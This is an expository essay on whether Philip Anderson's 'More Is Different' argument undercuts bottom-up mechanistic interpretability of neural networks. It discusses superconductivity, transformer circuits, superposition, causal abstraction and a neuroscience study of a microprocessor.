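# Anderson's reconstruction argument against bottom-up interpretability of neural networks

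## Anderson's claim about parts and wholes, and two ways to study a neural network

Anderson's reconstruction argument is that a person can know every law governing a system's parts and still be unable to work out from those laws what the whole system will do. Philip Warren Anderson, an American theoretical physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1977, presented it in a lecture in 1967 and published it in the journal *Science* in 1972. He was thinking mainly of solid matter, and less directly of biology and psychology. Since 2023, some AI researchers have used the argument against attempts to understand a neural network by identifying its small working components and building up from them.

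### What Anderson accepted and what he rejected

In *More Is Different* (1972), Anderson distinguishes two hypotheses. The reductionist hypothesis holds that one set of fundamental laws governs everything, including minds and bodies. Anderson accepts it "fully" and thinks nearly all working scientists do too. The constructionist hypothesis adds that one could start from those laws and derive everything else. Anderson denies that reductionism implies this. He was arguing against the opinion, which he had heard from physicists and engineers, that only people looking for basic laws do fundamental work and the rest of science applies the results.

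His reasons are scale and complexity. Extrapolating from the behaviour of a few particles does not explain the behaviour of an enormous number, and at each level of organisation new properties appear that require new concepts. Anderson orders the sciences so that the things each one studies obey the laws of the science below it. For example, cells obey the laws of molecular biology, and molecules obey the laws of many-particle physics. Even so, he writes that psychology "is not applied biology".

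Anderson describes the relation between a system and its parts as "intellectually a one-way street". He expects synthesis to be "all but impossible", but thinks analysis may be very fruitful, and he counts the reduction of genetics to biochemistry among its successes. So his argument applies mainly to reconstructing a system from its parts, and much less to breaking it down into them.

Readers disagree about how strong a claim "all but impossible" is. Chandra, Coleman and Yu, who all worked with Anderson as graduate students, write in their memoir *Philip Warren Anderson* (2025) that he argued collective phenomena "cannot be deduced" from the parts. The physicists Luu and Meißner argue in *On the Topic of Emergence from an Effective Field Theory Perspective* (2019) that he never says the deduction is impossible in principle, only that people may be unable to carry it out in practice. The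 article's wording and its most famous example both support Luu and Meißner's reading.

### Thirty years with the laws and without the explanation

In 1911 Heike Kamerlingh Onnes cooled mercury to about four degrees above absolute zero, and its electrical resistance vanished. The laws needed to explain this effect, called superconductivity, came with quantum mechanics in 1925 and 1926. John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer published the explanation in 1957. Anderson puts the gap between the laws and the explanation at 30 years.

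Superconductivity took so long to explain because physicists did not realize that electrons, which repel one another, form pairs in a superconductor, with vibrations of the surrounding atoms supplying the attraction. Many talented physicists had tried. *Failed theories of superconductivity* (Schmalian, 2010) counts Bohr, Bloch, Landau, Heisenberg, Born and Feynman among those who failed. Bloch became so discouraged that he proposed a mock theorem that every theory of superconductivity can be disproved. Quantum mechanics was already useful for studying other properties of solids. By 1928 Heisenberg had applied it to magnetism and Bloch to the motion of electrons in crystals.

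A correct theory of superconductors as a whole came well before a theory of their electrons. Walther Meissner and Robert Ochsenfeld had found that a superconductor pushes magnetic fields out of its interior, whatever its history. In 1935 Fritz and Heinz London started from the equation for charges that move without friction. It implied that an existing magnetic field would stay frozen inside the metal, which contradicted the experiment, so they changed the equation to fit. They could not say what the electrons were doing. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) takes "more is different" to mean this kind of compressed description of a system that still predicts its behavior. Heisenberg, who worked upward from the electrons after the war, treated the lack of resistance as the basic fact and the expulsion of the field as secondary. Schmalian identifies that choice as the flaw in Heisenberg's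 theory.

Still, the 1957 theory starts from the interactions of electrons and atoms, and it explains essentially all the properties of conventional superconductors, some of them with great precision. Physicists were therefore able to explain the whole from its parts, though it took decades and a concept that nobody had managed to deduce from the laws. That difficulty is good evidence that constructionism is a poor guide to how science gets done, but it doesn't suggest that explaining a whole from its parts must fail.

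### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are neural networks of a type called the transformer. A transformer receives text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces a probability for every token that could come next. It does this through arithmetic on two kinds of numbers, called weights and activations. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay fixed, while the network computes new activations for each text.

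Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe transformers in a form that suits people who want to study their parts. The network turns each token into a list of numbers, hundreds long in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. The lists then pass through a stack of layers (GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96), each containing attention heads and neurons. An attention head moves information from one token's position to another's. In "the cat that the dogs chased was", for instance, a head might carry the fact that "cat" is singular to the position where the model predicts the verb "was". A neuron works at a single position. It computes a weighted sum of the numbers there and, in the simplest design, outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise.

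Heads and neurons do not overwrite the list. They add to it, and the running sum has the name *residual stream*. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the list at any position after the last layer is

$$x_{\text{final}} = x_{\text{token}} + \sum(\text{contributions of heads}) + \sum(\text{contributions of neurons}),$$

and a last multiplication by a table of weights, followed by a normalisation, turns this into probabilities. The residual stream does no computing of its own. It is the channel through which earlier layers affect later ones, and it is crowded. One layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has numbers, so halfway through a 50-layer model about a hundred times as many neurons have contributed to the stream as it has places to hold their results.

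For a researcher who has the weights, reductionism about a transformer is true. The researcher knows the exact rule for every part, and it fits on a page, whereas physicists never knew the parts of mercury this well.

### Why single neurons make poor units

Some neurons stand for roughly one thing, but others respond to several different things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Such neurons are hard to interpret, and so are the connections between them. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the single weight between them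 stands for 25 possible relations.

The leading explanation is *superposition*: the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, or pattern across many neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) deliberately produced this effect by training tiny networks to compress five artificial features into two numbers and then recover them. The network kept only the two most important features when all five were always active, but began to store extra ones, with some overlap between them, when each was rarely active.

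The arithmetic shows why rarity matters. Let feature $i$ have strength $x_i$ and a direction $W_i$ of length one. The network stores the sum of all the $x_iW_i$. Reading feature $i$ back along its own direction gives

$$x_i + \sum_{j \neq i} x_j\,(W_i \cdot W_j).$$

The second term is interference from the other features. Five directions spaced evenly around a circle are 72 degrees apart, so each neighbour adds about 0.31 of its strength, while the two directions further away contribute with a negative sign. A neuron that outputs zero for any input below a threshold removes the negative interference and can remove the small positive interference too. Interference causes errors mostly when several features are active at once, which seldom happens if all of them are rare.

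Superposition is probably not the only reason neurons have mixed meanings. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules superposition out, and the neurons still had mixed meanings. They explain this with a network of one on-off neuron facing four equally likely situations, each with a different correct next token. The average prediction error is about 0.8 if the neuron responds to only one situation and about 0.7 if it responds to two without distinguishing them, so training favors a neuron with mixed meanings.

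### Features, circuits and ablations

For these reasons, researchers mostly work with *features* instead of neurons. A feature is a unit of the model's internal activity, usually a direction across many neurons, that stands for something a person can describe. Anthropic's summary of *Towards Monosemanticity* mentions features for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text, which the team extracted with a tool called a sparse autoencoder. This definition of a feature is loose. Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions in 2022 without committing to any, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) still listed the lack of a satisfactory definition as an open problem.

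A *circuit* is a set of components and the connections among them that together produce some behaviour. In InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues traced how neurons that respond to lines and simple curves feed neurons that respond to longer curves at a particular angle, which in turn feed detectors for circles and spirals.

Researchers test whether a component matters by *ablating* it and seeing what changes. They either set its activity to zero or replace it with its average over many texts. The average is often safer, because setting a component to zero can put the network into a state that never arises in normal use. An ablation shows that a behaviour depends on a component, but it doesn't by itself show what the component does.

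### Working up from components, working down from concepts

Bottom-up interpretability, also called mechanistic interpretability or circuit analysis, explains a network by finding small components and how they interact, then working upward. Sharkey and colleagues divide the work into splitting the network into parts, proposing a role for each part, and testing the proposals. Elhage and colleagues began with the smallest transformers they could make, hoping that patterns found there would recur in large ones. The approach is attractive because researchers do not have to guess in advance what the network uses. Image models, for example, often recognise elephants by texture rather than shape, and some have identified fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Chris Olah's group started this line of work at OpenAI and continued it at Anthropic, and teams at Google DeepMind and Apollo Research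 have also pursued it.

Top-down interpretability starts with a concept or behaviour that people already care about, such as honesty. The researcher records the activity of many neurons on texts that involve the concept and texts that do not, and looks for a pattern that distinguishes the two. The researcher can then monitor that pattern, or strengthen and weaken it to see whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly, without knowing which heads and neurons produced it. The method is quick, but it can mislead because a pattern that accompanies a concept may play no part in causing the behaviour, and the result depends heavily on the choice of texts. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety and Carnegie Mellon University, with collaborators elsewhere, named one version *representation engineering* in 2023. Sharkey and colleagues count work that starts from concepts as mechanistic interpretability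 too, though many researchers reserve that name for bottom-up work.

### Three senses of rebuilding

Whether anyone can rebuild a whole from its parts depends on what counts as rebuilding. A pendulum clock can illustrate three possibilities. In *simulation*, someone copies every wheel tooth for tooth, and the copy keeps time even if the copyist has no idea what the pendulum is for. In a *substitution test*, someone who thinks the escapement, the part that ticks, only lets a wheel advance one tooth per swing replaces it with a new part that does exactly that, then measures how well the clock still runs. In *prediction from parts*, someone who knows the pendulum's length and that its rod is steel predicts, before anyone has tried it, that the clock will lose about five seconds a day in a room ten degrees Celsius warmer.

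Anyone with a trained network's weights and enough computing power can reproduce its behavior by simulation, and companies do so constantly without understanding what they run. If constructionism meant only that such simulation is possible, it would hold for every neural network, and Anderson's argument would not apply to them.

The substitution test is more demanding, because the new part is built from someone's explanation of the original. Olah and colleagues did something close to it with the curve detectors. They set all the weights by hand, following their account of how the detectors work, and got artificial neurons that largely mimic the originals. A substitute can match the original more or less closely, and even a close match doesn't necessarily mean that anyone understands the whole, since the substitute can have too many parts for anyone to predict what it will do next.

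Predicting the whole from its parts is closest to what Anderson doubted, and the 1957 theory of superconductivity achieved it for superconductors. Sharkey and colleagues come close to defining understanding a network as using knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, though they also accept success at other practical goals. Such prediction is easy for a small enough transformer. Elhage and colleagues consider one with no layers. Without attention heads, it can't move information between positions, so it can only predict each token from the one just before it. At best it reproduces how often each token follows each other token, such as "Obama" after "Barack". For a model with one layer of attention heads and no neurons, they could still turn the weights into readable tables showing how an earlier token and the present one together change the odds of the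 next. They reported much less success with models that have neurons, as all full-scale language models do.

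## The argument against circuit analysis and the replies in principle

Researchers can predict the behavior of the very smallest transformers from their parts. Critics of circuit analysis doubt that anyone will manage this for a large model, and some draw on Anderson. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) cite "More Is Different" in the introduction to *Representation Engineering* for the view that complex phenomena "cannot simply be explained from the bottom-up". They add that researchers must also work from the top down, with units that suit the phenomenon.

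Zou and colleagues compare this with an older disagreement in neuroscience, which David Barack and John Krakauer described in 2021. On the Sherringtonian view, thinking results from connections between particular neurons. A tap below the kneecap makes the leg kick, for instance, because a sensory neuron from the thigh connects to a motor neuron in the spinal cord. On the Hopfieldian view, thinking results from patterns of activity across whole populations of neurons, and researchers can study those patterns without tracing the wiring. Zou and colleagues group circuit analysis with the Sherringtonian view, which in their opinion has explained simple mechanisms but has had little success with complex ones.

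Appendix A of the paper echoes Anderson's line about biology and chemistry: representation engineering "is not applied mechanistic interpretability, just as biology is not applied chemistry". The appendix gives two reasons for doubting low-level explanations. First, emergent phenomena are by definition absent from the parts, so a researcher who looks only at parts may miss them. Second, changing one low-level mechanism often has scattered, unexpected effects, which is why safety engineers commonly control complex systems from the top down.

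In the appendix, Zou and colleagues accept that interactions among neurons in principle determine a network's representations, and only question whether it is useful to study representations that way. They want research on both neurons and representations, with "staircases" between the two levels, an image they take from the physicist Murray Gell-Mann. Elsewhere in the paper, they call it unlikely that circuits can fully explain a network "even in principle", partly because networks often keep working after researchers remove whole layers. But if neurons determine the representations, then some explanation in terms of neurons exists, however long and untidy, so the two statements are hard to reconcile unless "circuit" means something narrow, like a diagram in which each part has one job.

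### The case for scaling circuit work down

Dan Hendrycks, the last-named author of *Representation Engineering*, and Laura Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, May 2025) that the field should devote less to circuits. They do not mention Anderson, but their reasoning is similar. They point out that meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following every molecule of air, and that few psychologists explain what someone did by adding up every neuron's contribution. They argue that language models are complex systems of the same kind, with huge numbers of weak, nonlinear connections and emergent properties that a smaller collection of the same parts would lack.

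The weather example supports a weaker conclusion than the one drawn from it. Conventional forecasts divide the atmosphere into cells, often several kilometres across, and compute how air, heat and moisture move between neighbouring cells. Forecasters therefore do build a storm up from smaller parts, though these are far larger than molecules. The example is a good reason to choose parts larger than neurons, which circuit researchers had already done when they turned to features.

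Hendrycks and Hiscott use an example from psychology of a driver who picks one of two similar parking spaces and can't say why, because too many small influences went into the choice. They suspect that an advanced model's reasoning is just as hard to spell out, and that it may not follow any process a person could grasp. But the driver's difficulty is mainly with introspection, which is a good reason to distrust a model's own account of its reasoning. A researcher who studies the model from outside doesn't depend on that account and can record every number the model computes.

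Emergence alone is not strong evidence against circuit analysis either. A clockmaker can explain how a pendulum clock keeps time by describing the wheels, the pendulum and how they interact, even though no single wheel keeps time.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite the field's record, including disappointing results with sparse autoencoders. They conclude that researchers can continue circuit analysis but should put fewer resources into it and plan on the assumption that it will fail.

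### The argument in premises

Taken together, the two publications and Anderson's article suggest an argument like this:

1. A large language model is a complex system, with a huge number of parts that interact in nonlinear ways.
2. The behaviours that matter most for safety, such as deception, are emergent: they belong to the whole model and to none of its parts.
3. People who know the parts of a complex system, and the rules those parts follow, usually can't work out from them what the whole will do.
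4. Circuit analysis tries to explain a model's behaviour by working up from its parts.
5. So circuit analysis will probably not explain the behaviours that matter most for safety.
6. Top-down methods can detect and change these behaviours without an account of the parts.
7. So researchers should move money and people from circuit analysis to top-down methods.

Premise 3 comes from Anderson. How strongly it supports the critic's case depends on whether the critic is claiming that circuit analysis is impossible, impractical, or a worse use of money and people than the alternatives.

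The premises don't show that bottom-up interpretability is impossible. Premise 3 is about what people usually manage, and physicists eventually explained superconductors from electrons and atoms.

Whether circuit analysis is impractical depends on how much work an explanation takes and how quickly the tools improve. The word Hendrycks and Hiscott use most often is "intractable", and Anderson's history of superconductivity gives them some support, since it shows that a field can spend decades on a problem of this kind. But software may take over much of the manual effort of finding circuits, which Zou and colleagues named in 2023 as a limit on the approach.

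Hendrycks and Hiscott ultimately act on the claim about money and people, which hardly depends on Anderson's argument. Circuit analysis could work, slowly, and still be a poor investment if top-down methods achieve more for the same money. It could also deserve support despite being very hard, if top-down methods turn out to be unreliable. The comparison rests on premise 6, a claim about how well particular methods perform. Because the comparison is about where the next researcher should go, even a clear win for top-down methods wouldn't imply that nobody should study circuits.

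### What emergence requires

Premise 2 relies on the word "emergent", which language model researchers often use for a sudden jump in ability as models grow. On one test of three-digit addition, for example, models with 6 billion and 13 billion weights scored 1% and 8%, and a model with 175 billion scored 80%. In *Large Language Models and Emergence* (journal version 2026), David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell argue that such a jump is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence.

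On their account, a property is emergent only if a simpler, higher-level description can predict the system without the lower-level details. Fluids are the standard example. Tracking water molecule by molecule requires the position and momentum of each one, whereas fluid dynamics can predict how the water will flow using only bulk quantities such as pressure.

They doubt that language models resemble fluids in this respect. Water molecules are all alike, so any order in the liquid must come from simple interactions among them, which they call "knowledge-out" emergence. Training, by contrast, adjusts each weight separately to fit an enormous amount of text, and the structure of the text may enter the weights piece by piece, which they call "knowledge-in". In the extreme case, the network would hold a separate piece of machinery for every regularity in the text, and no simpler description of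 the network would exist.

Both kinds of network could behave identically, so Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell hold that behaviour alone can't establish emergence and that researchers have to look inside the network. One of their examples is a transformer that learned the board game Othello from lists of legal moves. Researchers found what seemed to be a compact representation of the board in its activity, though a later study described it as a large "bag of heuristics". Krakauer and his coauthors consider the evidence that the network used this representation weak. Zou and colleagues view it more favourably, noting that researchers changed the network's behaviour by editing the representation.

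On this account of emergence, premise 2 is a poor reason to ignore a model's parts, because researchers need to examine the parts to find out whether the premise is true. If deception in a language model has a simple higher-level description, top-down methods could find it. But if deception is a collection of many separate habits, neither approach can find a short account of it, and a top-down method may detect only the habits that its example texts bring out.

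### Terabytes of weights and a paragraph of explanation

Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue from the difference in size between a model and its explanation. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while people want an explanation they can hold in their heads, about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. If a text that short captured what the model does, the model itself could probably be far smaller. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether a picture contains a pedestrian, someone would have solved that problem long ago.

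This is right as a claim about complete explanations. A kilobyte holds 8,000 bits, so there are at most $2^{8000}$ different texts of that length, but there are $2^{8{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ possible terabyte files. Almost none of those files can have a complete description one kilobyte long. Trained weights are not random, and engineers do compress models, but by nowhere near the factor of a billion needed to fit a terabyte into a kilobyte.

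An explanation of one behaviour doesn't have to compress the whole model, though. The human genome takes up about 750 megabytes, but the cause of sickle-cell disease fits into a sentence: a change to one letter of one gene makes haemoglobin molecules stick together after they release their oxygen, which bends red blood cells out of shape. This explanation helps doctors predict who will have the disease, although it covers almost none of the rest of the genome. It does depend on background knowledge about cells that fills textbooks, but nobody has to hold all of that in mind at once.

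Other traits have no short explanation. Geneticists have linked height to about 12,000 places in the genome, and no one can explain in a paragraph why one person is taller than another. The length of a good explanation therefore varies with the behaviour, and researchers can't tell in advance which behaviours of a language model have a short explanation, as sickle-cell disease does, and which need a long one, as height does.

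Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument is stronger when it concerns edge cases. A short explanation describes the usual pattern and omits the exceptions, which are often the dangerous cases. They cite the psychologist Bob Rehder, who warns that people who look for explanations search for general patterns and may overlook exceptions. Suppose a company wants to be sure that its model will never help anyone make a biological weapon. The company needs to know how the model normally refuses, and also which strange prompts make that mechanism fail. The compression argument seems to deserve considerable weight for assurances of this kind.

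The objection that short descriptions leave out too much also applies to top-down methods. A direction representing honesty in a model whose residual stream has 8,000 numbers takes up 16 kilobytes at two bytes per number. It leaves out nearly everything in the weights, and only testing can show whether it covers the exceptions. The objection is also in some tension with the appeal to emergence. On Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell's account, an emergent behaviour has a short description that predicts it, while Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that short descriptions can capture what a model does. They could both be right if the short description covers typical behaviour and misses the exceptions, but then top-down methods would miss the exceptions too.

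### Taking apart, looking inside and choosing the parts

Defenders of circuit analysis can also appeal to Anderson, who doubted synthesis but expected analysis to be fruitful. One of his examples is Brian Josephson's 1962 prediction that a current can flow between two superconductors through a thin insulating layer without any voltage. Anderson thinks Josephson would probably have missed this without an understanding of the order inside a superconductor. He also rejects the advice that each science should keep to itself, and recommends building connections between them.

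Much circuit research is analysis in this sense. Researchers usually start from something a trained model already does and look for the components responsible, rather than deducing its behavior from the rules of a transformer. Anderson's doubts about synthesis don't apply until the next step, when researchers put the components back together and predict what the model will do in new conditions. Both sides can rely on Anderson's authority only to a limited extent, however, because he warns that there may be "no useful parallel" between the way complexity arises in simple physical systems and the way it arises in truly complex biological and cultural ones.

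Neural networks also differ in how much access researchers have to them. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes networks as "completely closed and controlled systems". A researcher with the weights can record every activation, run the same input again, change one number and observe the effect. Nobody can do this with the electrons in a piece of mercury or the neurons in a human brain. Anderson thought that even a computer would not help derive the shape of an atomic nucleus from the fundamental laws. His reason was that the shape is exactly defined only for a body with infinitely many particles, whereas a neural network is finite and researchers run it routinely.

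Still, access only makes it easy to check an idea. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 144 attention heads, and there are about $2 \times 10^{43}$ ways to choose which of them to remove. Researchers can't try them all, so they need a good guess about where to look. In the case of superconductivity, physicists lacked a concept, and better access to a network doesn't supply one.

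Researchers are also free to choose the parts, as Anderson's ammonia example shows. Chemists describe the molecule as a pyramid, with a nitrogen atom above three hydrogen atoms, and the pyramid turns inside out about 30 billion times a second. According to quantum mechanics, a state of the molecule that doesn't change over time is an equal mixture of the two orientations and so isn't a pyramid. Yet Anderson challenges readers to predict the flipping from quantum mechanics without using the pyramid. The laws don't specify the pyramid as the helpful unit, so somebody had to find it. Features have a similar role in networks, because researchers find them only after training.

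Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, use this flexibility to answer Hendrycks and Hiscott. Mechanisms contain other mechanisms. For example, a firing neuron is one part of a reflex, and the opening and closing of ion channels explains the firing. They argue that no level is uniquely mechanistic and that a network has no single correct division into parts. They judge a division by whether it helps people understand, predict and change what the network does. They conclude that researchers can safely dismiss the charge of reductionism.

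That seems right, but it depends on a very broad definition of "mechanism". A pattern of activity that represents honesty might then count as part of a mechanism, and the disagreement would be about which parts are worth looking for. It also does not follow that anyone will find parts good enough to explain a large model.

Some leading circuit researchers expect to need several levels of description. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath wrote in 2025 that understanding AI models will take a "patchwork" of models and tools, much as biology has molecular biology, systems biology and ecology. They credit observation of behaviour with many discoveries, including in-context learning (a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt). They would use methods that make few assumptions to suggest hypotheses, and targeted experiments to test them. This is close to the staircases that Zou and colleagues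 wanted in 2023. The remaining disagreement is largely about budgets and how to tell whether a description at one level fits the level below.

### A test of whether a description fits

Causal abstraction is a formal version of that test. A high-level description is a causal abstraction of a network if each variable in the description corresponds to some part of the network's activity, and changing the variable affects the description's output in the same way that changing that activity affects the network's output. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes it as the theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability.

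Geiger and colleagues illustrate it with a network that adds three numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$, each between 0 and 9. Someone might guess that the network first computes $S = x + y$ and then adds $z$. To test this, a researcher picks a location $L$ in the network that might hold $S$, and proceeds as follows:

1. Run the network on (4, 5, 6) and record the activity at $L$.
2. Run it on (1, 2, 3), for which the normal answer is 6, but replace the activity at $L$ with the recorded activity.
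3. Compare the answer with what the description predicts. If $L$ holds $x + y$, the network should now add 4 + 5 to 3 and give 12.

This is an *interchange intervention*. Write $C$ for the description, $N$ for the network, $a$ for the original input and $a'$ for the input that supplies the replacement. The description passes if

$$C_{S \leftarrow a'}(a) = N_{L \leftarrow a'}(a)$$

for every choice of $a$ and $a'$. With three digits there are a thousand inputs and therefore a million pairs. A full proof also requires a similar test for the place where the network keeps $z$.

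A single pair proves little. With the numbers above, the network would also give 12 if $L$ held $y + z$ (1 + 5 + 6) or $x + z$ (4 + 2 + 6). Taking the replacement from (2, 5, 9) separates the possibilities:

| What the network uses from $L$ | Answer for (1, 2, 3) after the swap |
|---|---|
| $x + y$ | 2 + 5 + 3 = 10 |
| $y + z$ | 1 + 5 + 9 = 15 |
| $x + z$ | 2 + 2 + 9 = 13 |
| $x + y + z$ | 2 + 5 + 9 = 16 |
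| nothing | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 |

The last row makes the method better than a search for correlations. The activity at $L$ might track $x + y$ perfectly even if the rest of the network does not use it, and the swap would reveal this.

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, tried this on GPT-2 small after training it to add three numbers from 1 to 10 without mistakes. Up to the fourth of its 12 layers, they could locate each of the three numbers separately. By layer 11 they could locate only the total. In the layers between, the sum of the first two numbers, $x + y$, fitted better than the other two partial sums, probably because attention in GPT-2 doesn't reach later tokens, so the model can use the first number but not the third when it processes the second. None of the partial sums fitted these layers completely.

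They concluded that the model represents different quantities for different inputs, so they combined several descriptions and applied each to the inputs it suited. This improved the fit, but *faithfulness*, the degree to which an explanation describes the mechanism the model uses, still fell as they tried to explain more inputs. They measured faithfulness as the share of swaps whose result the description predicted correctly. The result gives some support to critics of circuit analysis, because even for a sum of three small numbers, the first account a person would think of is only partly true.

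Geiger and colleagues had also found a partial fit in a language task. They trained networks to judge how pairs of sentences are related, such as whether "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". A network based on BERT, a language model from Google, got 88% right, and its activity partly matched a logical procedure that works through the sentences phrase by phrase. An older type of network got 46% right and showed no such match.

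In all these experiments, the researchers started with a description in mind. Causal abstraction can test a concept like the electron pair, but someone has to think of the concept first.

### When any algorithm fits any network

The test also needs a rule for reading a variable from the network's activity. The simplest rule assigns each variable its own set of neurons. Pîslar and colleagues used a linear rule, which assigns each variable a set of directions across many neurons. A network might store information in more complicated ways, which is one argument for allowing any rule.

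Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under a few conditions, if the rule can be any reversible function of a layer's activity, then every algorithm for a task fits every network that performs the task. The test then cannot show which algorithm a network uses. The main conditions are that different inputs always produce different activity in every layer, and that each layer has, for every possible output, some pattern of activity that leads to it. Sutter and colleagues argue that real language models come close to meeting these conditions.

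The adding network shows how this can happen. Suppose someone claims that it first checks whether $x$ is odd, sets aside 1 if so, adds up what is left and puts the 1 back at the end. This is a roundabout way to add, but it gives correct sums. If the claim is right, replacing the result of the check for (1, 2, 3) with the result for (2, 5, 9) should change the answer from 6 to 5, because 2 is even and there is no 1 to put back. Now take a layer whose activity still identifies the input. A flexible enough rule can translate that activity into two items, "whether $x$ is odd" and "everything else". After the swap, the rule translates the two items back into the activity that the network would have for (0, 2, 3), and the network outputs 5. The description passes the test even though the network never checks whether $x$ is odd and only the rule does.

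Sutter and colleagues showed that this problem also arises in practice. They used Pythia, a family of small language models, and texts that introduce two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and end with one giving something to the other. The model should continue with the recipient's name. The algorithm they tested checks the order in which the names appear. With a flexible rule, it fitted models with random weights on 100% of the swaps, even though such models can't do the task. With a linear rule, the fit was nearly perfect only once a model had finished training, and it roughly followed the model's performance.

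Researchers can therefore keep the test meaningful by allowing only linear rules, but this assumes that networks store information linearly. The evidence so far mostly supports that assumption. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that stores such a variable nonlinearly, although small networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols do. Sutter and colleagues also lean toward the linear view but say they can't justify it formally.

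Another safeguard is to test a rule on new cases. Sutter and colleagues found the flexible rule using one set of names, but it no longer fit when they tested it on a different set. Top-down methods need the same check because their results also depend on which texts the researcher chose.

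## A microprocessor and a fly brain: systems whose wiring is fully known

Neuroscientists argued about parts and wholes long before AI researchers did, but they could rarely check whether a method gave the right answer, because nobody fully knows how a brain works. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) avoided this problem by applying standard neuroscience methods to a computer chip, which engineers understand completely.

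### Three video games on a simulated chip

The chip was the MOS 6502. It and a nearly identical version ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and Atari's video game console. A group called Visual6502 had dissolved the casing of several chips in hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope and worked out how 3,510 transistors, which are tiny electrical switches, connect to one another. A computer can use this wiring diagram to simulate the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire accurately enough to run the original games.

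Jonas and Kording began with a complete simulation of the microprocessor. They ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall for ten seconds each, and treated each game as a different behaviour of the same animal. The simulator was too slow for anyone to play the games, so the chip only started them up.

They also knew what a good explanation of the chip would look like, because engineering students learn it. The chip reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and switches on the circuits that carry it out. An instruction might be to add the numbers in two registers, which are small storage locations inside the chip. The circuit that adds them is built from one-digit adders, each adder from logic gates, and each gate from a few transistors.

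Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time by fixing each in its "on" state, and checked whether the game still drew its first picture. Disabling 1,565 of them made no difference, and disabling any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. A further 200 were necessary for exactly two games and 186 for only one. (These counts add up to 3,511, so one of them must be slightly off.)

Someone who got the same results from a brain might claim to have discovered Donkey Kong neurons. Jonas and Kording call that reading of their own data "grossly misleading", because no transistor is specialised for a game. Each one helps with some simple operation, and games differ in which operations they use while starting up. If Donkey Kong were the only one of the three games to subtract while starting up, every transistor needed only for subtraction would look specific to Donkey Kong. Testing a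 fourth game that also subtracts would show that these transistors are not specific to it.

Neuroscientists often describe a neuron by its tuning curve, which shows how its firing rate varies with some property of what the animal sees. Jonas and Kording counted each time a transistor switched from off to on as a "spike" and compared its spike rate with the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel. A few transistors had strong tuning, some with a single peak. But Jonas and Kording knew that none of the five examples they present directly helps set the brightness. Their activity and the brightness probably both changed with the stage of the game.

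Methods that analyze many transistors together did little better. Averaging the activity in each region of the chip produced rhythms that resemble brain waves, though on the chip they are a by-product of the computation. A statistical test of whether one region influences another found some true connections, such as the one from the registers to the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. But when the chip ran Pitfall, the test missed the connection from the accumulator back to the registers, and when it ran Donkey Kong, the test reported communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently.

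The last analysis summarised the activity of all 3,510 transistors as six patterns that rise and fall over time. Some of the patterns closely followed the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both signals are real, but knowing them explains very little about how the chip computes. The tuning curves started from a concept, brightness, and the six patterns came from all the transistors, but neither analysis identified the chip's registers or instructions. The case therefore gives no special support to top-down methods.

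### Marr's three levels

Engineers understand the 6502, so its behaviour can be explained from its transistors. The explanation goes through gates, adders and registers to the instruction set, the list of operations a programmer can use. Jonas and Kording's analyses failed because they didn't look for these intermediate units.

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which someone can explain a system that processes information. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) illustrate them with a cash register:

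- The *computational* level is what the system does. The cash register adds.
- The *algorithmic* level is how it represents the information and what steps it follows. A register that uses decimal numbers adds the last digits first and carries to the next column when a sum reaches ten.
- The *implementation* level is the physical machinery that carries out the steps, which could be gears or silicon.

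Jonas and Kording mostly measured the implementation level, but the explanation they hoped for is largely algorithmic. He and colleagues recommend Marr's levels to AI researchers, and they cite Anderson for the view that low-level descriptions reveal little about a neural network's behaviour. They also repeat Marr's advice to study bird flight by starting with aerodynamics rather than the material of feathers. This is good advice when a science like aerodynamics already exists, but without one researchers may have to work on several levels at once. He and colleagues point out that knowing the machinery helps rule out algorithms it could not run.

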